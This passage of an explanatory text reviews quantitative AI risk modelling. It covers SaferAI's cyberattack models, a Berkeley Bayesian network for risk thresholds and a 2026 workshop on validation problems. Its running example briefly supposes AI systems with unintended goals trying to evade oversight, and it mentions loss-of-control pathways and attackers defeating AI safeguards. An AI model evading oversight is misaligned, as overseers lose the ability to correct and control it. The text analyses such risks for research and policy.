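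For simplicity, the models set the leak, the probability that a step succeeds by an unlisted route, to zero. Suppose an expert gives a step a 0.6 chance of success, but the model lists only two independent routes with probabilities of 0.3 each. The OR gate then gives 0.51, which leaves out 0.09 of her estimate. A modeler who splits a step under an OR gate therefore needs to either include a leak or compare the result with the expert's estimate of the whole step.

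The AND gate formula in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also contains a mistake. It multiplies together pⱼ raised to the power xⱼ, where xⱼ is 1 if input j is present and 0 if it is absent. An absent input therefore contributes a factor of 1, so the formula gives an attack a success probability of 1 when every input is absent. The probability should be zero whenever a necessary input is absent. The paper calculates whole attack paths with an ordinary product, so the mistake probably didn't affect any results.

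### Where SaferAI's numbers came from

Murray and colleagues took the figures for attacks without AI from incident data, case studies and published reports, and one expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. These experts estimated it for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Simulated experts, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

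In the human study, experts estimated each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which produced the 50 questions per expert described earlier. The levels came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. For each question, experts supposed that a given task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably complete, and then estimated the factor. Each factor depended on only one benchmark. If every factor had depended on both, its table would have had 25 rows instead of five, and each expert would have faced 250 questions.

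This saves a lot of work, but some factors have no suitable benchmark. For example, neither test measures how well an AI system can manipulate people, so the estimators had to guess at that skill from performance on technical tasks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical system that could complete every task in the two benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because most of them come from one language model and AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025.

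To combine the estimates, the team fitted a beta distribution to each probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the three values are 10, 20 and 90 attackers, the mean is 30, which is 50% higher than the most likely value of 20. The simulation described earlier then draws its values from these distributions.

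The resulting spread shows how unsure the experts are about averages, but not how much damage varies from year to year, which matters for catastrophes. For example, if an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the experts were certain of the probability and the damage, every run of the simulation would give $1 billion, and the results would show no chance of a year with more than $10 billion of damage, even though the true chance is 1%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the method probably underestimates risks with extreme outcomes and recommends modelling them separately.

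### What an underparameterised network can answer

Murray and colleagues call their network "somewhat underparameterized", meaning it has fewer probabilities than a complete Bayesian network would need. They asked how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one succeeds, but not if the previous one fails. This is enough to calculate the probability that the whole attack succeeds, because any failure ends the attack.

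Suppose an attack needs two steps, A and B. A succeeds with probability 0.5, and B succeeds with probability 0.6 if A does. A complete network also needs the probability that B succeeds if A fails, say 0.2. The two versions give these answers:

| Question | Without the third number | With the third number |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are both steps to succeed? | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| How likely are both to succeed if a new defence halves the chance of A? | 0.15 | 0.15 |
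| How likely is B to succeed overall? | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.40 |
| If B has succeeded, how likely is it that A did? | 0.375 to 1 | 0.75 |

The second row assumes that the new defence doesn't affect B. The last two rows show what Murray and colleagues mean when they write that their network can't support "arbitrary inference". An investigator who finds evidence of one step can't use the network to work out whether another has succeeded. If B were impossible without A, the missing number would be zero and the problem would disappear. But Murray and colleagues can't assume this because, as they point out, attackers may use tactics in a different order or more than once.

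For an attack with ten steps, the shorter version needs ten numbers at each level of AI capability. The complete version would need 19 if each step depended directly only on the one before it. With five levels of capability, the totals are 50 and 95. Leaving out the extra 45 is sensible if the modeller only wants the probability that the attack succeeds.

Murray and colleagues state that conditioning on the previous step alone gives the same result as conditioning on all the earlier steps. This is true if each step depends directly only on the one before it, but it can fail if a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects every step. Suppose attackers, like the candidate in the earlier election example, are equally likely to be strong, with a 0.85 chance of success at each of six steps, or weak, with a 0.15 chance. An expert who knows only that the previous step succeeded gives the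 first step 0.5 and each later step 0.745, and her six answers multiply to 0.11. If she knows that all the earlier steps succeeded, her answers multiply to the correct 0.19. SaferAI's scenarios specify the attacker's level, which should make this gap smaller, but each question should still state that every earlier step has succeeded.

### The Berkeley network for risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, design a network to assess whether an AI system has made the risk of cyberattacks intolerable. They start from the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. They criticise these thresholds for using yes-or-no cut-offs and undefined words such as "meaningful", and for often not specifying whether a novice or an expert is using the AI system.

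Researchers have identified six elements that recur in the companies' thresholds, including the attacker's skill and whether AI can carry out a whole operation without human help. The modeller would divide each element into measurable variables, each with its own node, and connect these to a final node for the threshold. The final node could have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Merging these levels into one node is suitable because only one can be correct at a time.

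The tables could easily become too large. If all six elements had three states and fed directly into the final node, that node's table would need 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 free entries. Putting three elements under each of two three-state intermediate nodes would reduce the total to 54 + 54 + 27 = 135. The intermediate nodes would have to be meaningful to the experts, unlike "Danger" and "Trigger" in the earlier example.

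Defences have their own nodes in this design. In SaferAI's models, the strength of the defence is part of the target's description and affects the probability of each step, so a new security measure that affects four steps would require four new estimates at every level of AI capability. In the Berkeley design, the modeller changes the state of one node, and the network updates everything that depends on it. The node can also represent a defence that fails against several steps at once. However, each yes-or-no defence doubles the size of the table for every node it points to.

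The white paper is mainly a guide to building such a network, with phishing as its case study. It recommends combining experts' answers with test results and incident data by treating each expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert gives a step a 0.3 chance of success and her estimate counts as ten observations (three successes and seven failures). If the step then succeeds in five out of ten real tests, the updated estimate is 8/20 = 0.40. If her estimate had counted as 100 observations, the result would be 35/110 = 0.32.

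Jackson and colleagues suggest basing this weight on the expert's confidence in her answer. An overconfident expert would then be the hardest to correct with data. It would be safer to base the weight on the expert's performance on seed questions, as in Cooke's model.

SaferAI's simulations use experts' ranges where data are missing, so Monte Carlo simulation doesn't need historical data any more than a Bayesian network does. The white paper, however, gives simulation's typical need for historical data as one reason to prefer networks. A network can usefully produce an answer from sparse data, but the answer looks the same whether its inputs are measurements or guesses. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may be too little data to draw any meaningful conclusion about a threshold from a complex network.

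Bayesian networks also can't contain loops. Successful attacks lead companies to improve their defences, which changes later attacks, but arrows in both directions between attacks and defences would form a loop. The modeller can avoid this by using separate nodes for each year, so that attacks in 2027 affect defences in 2028, which affect attacks in 2029. Covering ten years this way takes up to ten copies of each node and requires assumptions about how quickly defenders respond.

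### What the 2026 workshop concluded

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a workshop with 22 experts at which the SaferAI and Berkeley teams compared their approaches. The leaders of both projects wrote the paper together, so it is not an independent review, but they are candid about the limits of both methods.

Researchers have not agreed on a type of diagram. The candidates include fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams (Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions, like the interventions in ASI-PATH). Two teams that model the same risk with different diagrams may find it hard to compare their results. Shared building blocks could help, but according to the workshop paper, risks such as loss of control have no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Two teams could therefore break "oversight fails"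 down in very different ways.

The participants doubted the value of extra detail when data are sparse and thought that coarser models might give more stable results. They suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to reach at least an order-of-magnitude estimate. An estimate of "somewhere around 1 in 20" would be precise enough for a regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000, but not for one with a limit of 1 in 15.

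Any set of scenarios, however detailed, leaves some out, and the workshop paper suggests that many current methods may therefore give lower bounds on the total risk. SaferAI's nine scenarios are under 2% of the 560 combinations, but the team chose them for their importance, so they probably account for a much larger share of the damage.

A partial list gives a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. Suppose a modeller leaves war out of the running example. The remaining pathways, misuse and loss of control, have a combined probability of 0.049, which is below the full total of 0.059. But if experts overestimate both by 30%, the result is 0.064, which is above the full total. This could happen, because people in the earlier experiments who didn't see a branch tended to give part of its share to the others.

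A sound lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a regulator's limit, but never that the risk is below it. The workshop paper therefore recommends conservative assumptions and upper bounds for setting thresholds, while lower bounds may be good enough for choosing between countermeasures.

This difference is one reason the participants expected the field to need several models. A model for a threshold has to be accurate near the limit, and a model for choosing countermeasures has to represent how each one works. The other reason is that comparing models shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues think people can have more confidence in a result if two models with different structures agree on it. But that depends on how different the models are, because two models that both set the leak to zero could agree closely and both give estimates that are too low.

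### Why nobody can check the models against outcomes

People usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. That isn't possible for these models, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and the models are meant to be useful before they do.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs would also teach modellers little, because one outcome does little to distinguish between two models that both give catastrophe a low probability. In the running example, the probability was 0.059 in the model where AI systems' goals don't affect oversight and 0.088 in the model where systems with unintended goals try to evade it. Suppose someone considers the two models equally credible. If the period passes without a catastrophe, her confidence in the first model should rise from 50% to only 51%, because 0.941/(0.941 + 0.912) = 0.51. If a catastrophe does occur, her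 confidence in the second model should rise to only 60%.

Models of cyber risk are easier to check, because attacks happen every year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If damage stays level, something in the model needs review. But the workshop participants pointed out that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and incident reports rarely record whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, attacks that didn't involve it will also become harder to find, and SaferAI's method needs those attacks for its baseline.

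Experiments can test parts of a model. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well novices do on a task with and without access to an AI system, using a separate group for each condition. If a model predicts that AI raises the chance of success at one step from 0.2 to 0.5, a study like this can check that prediction. It can't show how many people would attempt a real attack or how defenders would respond.

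Modellers can also test whether a model is stable by checking whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers, as the workshop paper suggests. A model that fails this test is a poor guide to where a government should spend money. Passing doesn't show that the model is accurate, because the experts could share a mistake or the diagram could lack an important pathway.

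The Berkeley group proposes further checks, including whether the network covers the whole threshold and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from the information available beforehand. The second check is useful only if the network's builders don't already know about the incidents, because otherwise they may add the nodes that explain those incidents.

Participants in the workshop considered it more practical to track a risk model's assumptions. For each probability, the modeller records the evidence behind it and what would make it out of date. In the running example, the 0.10 probability that attackers defeat an AI model's safeguards might be based on tests of one year's AI systems. If a much more capable system were released, the modeller would have reason to ask the experts for a new estimate, even if the next scheduled review were months away.
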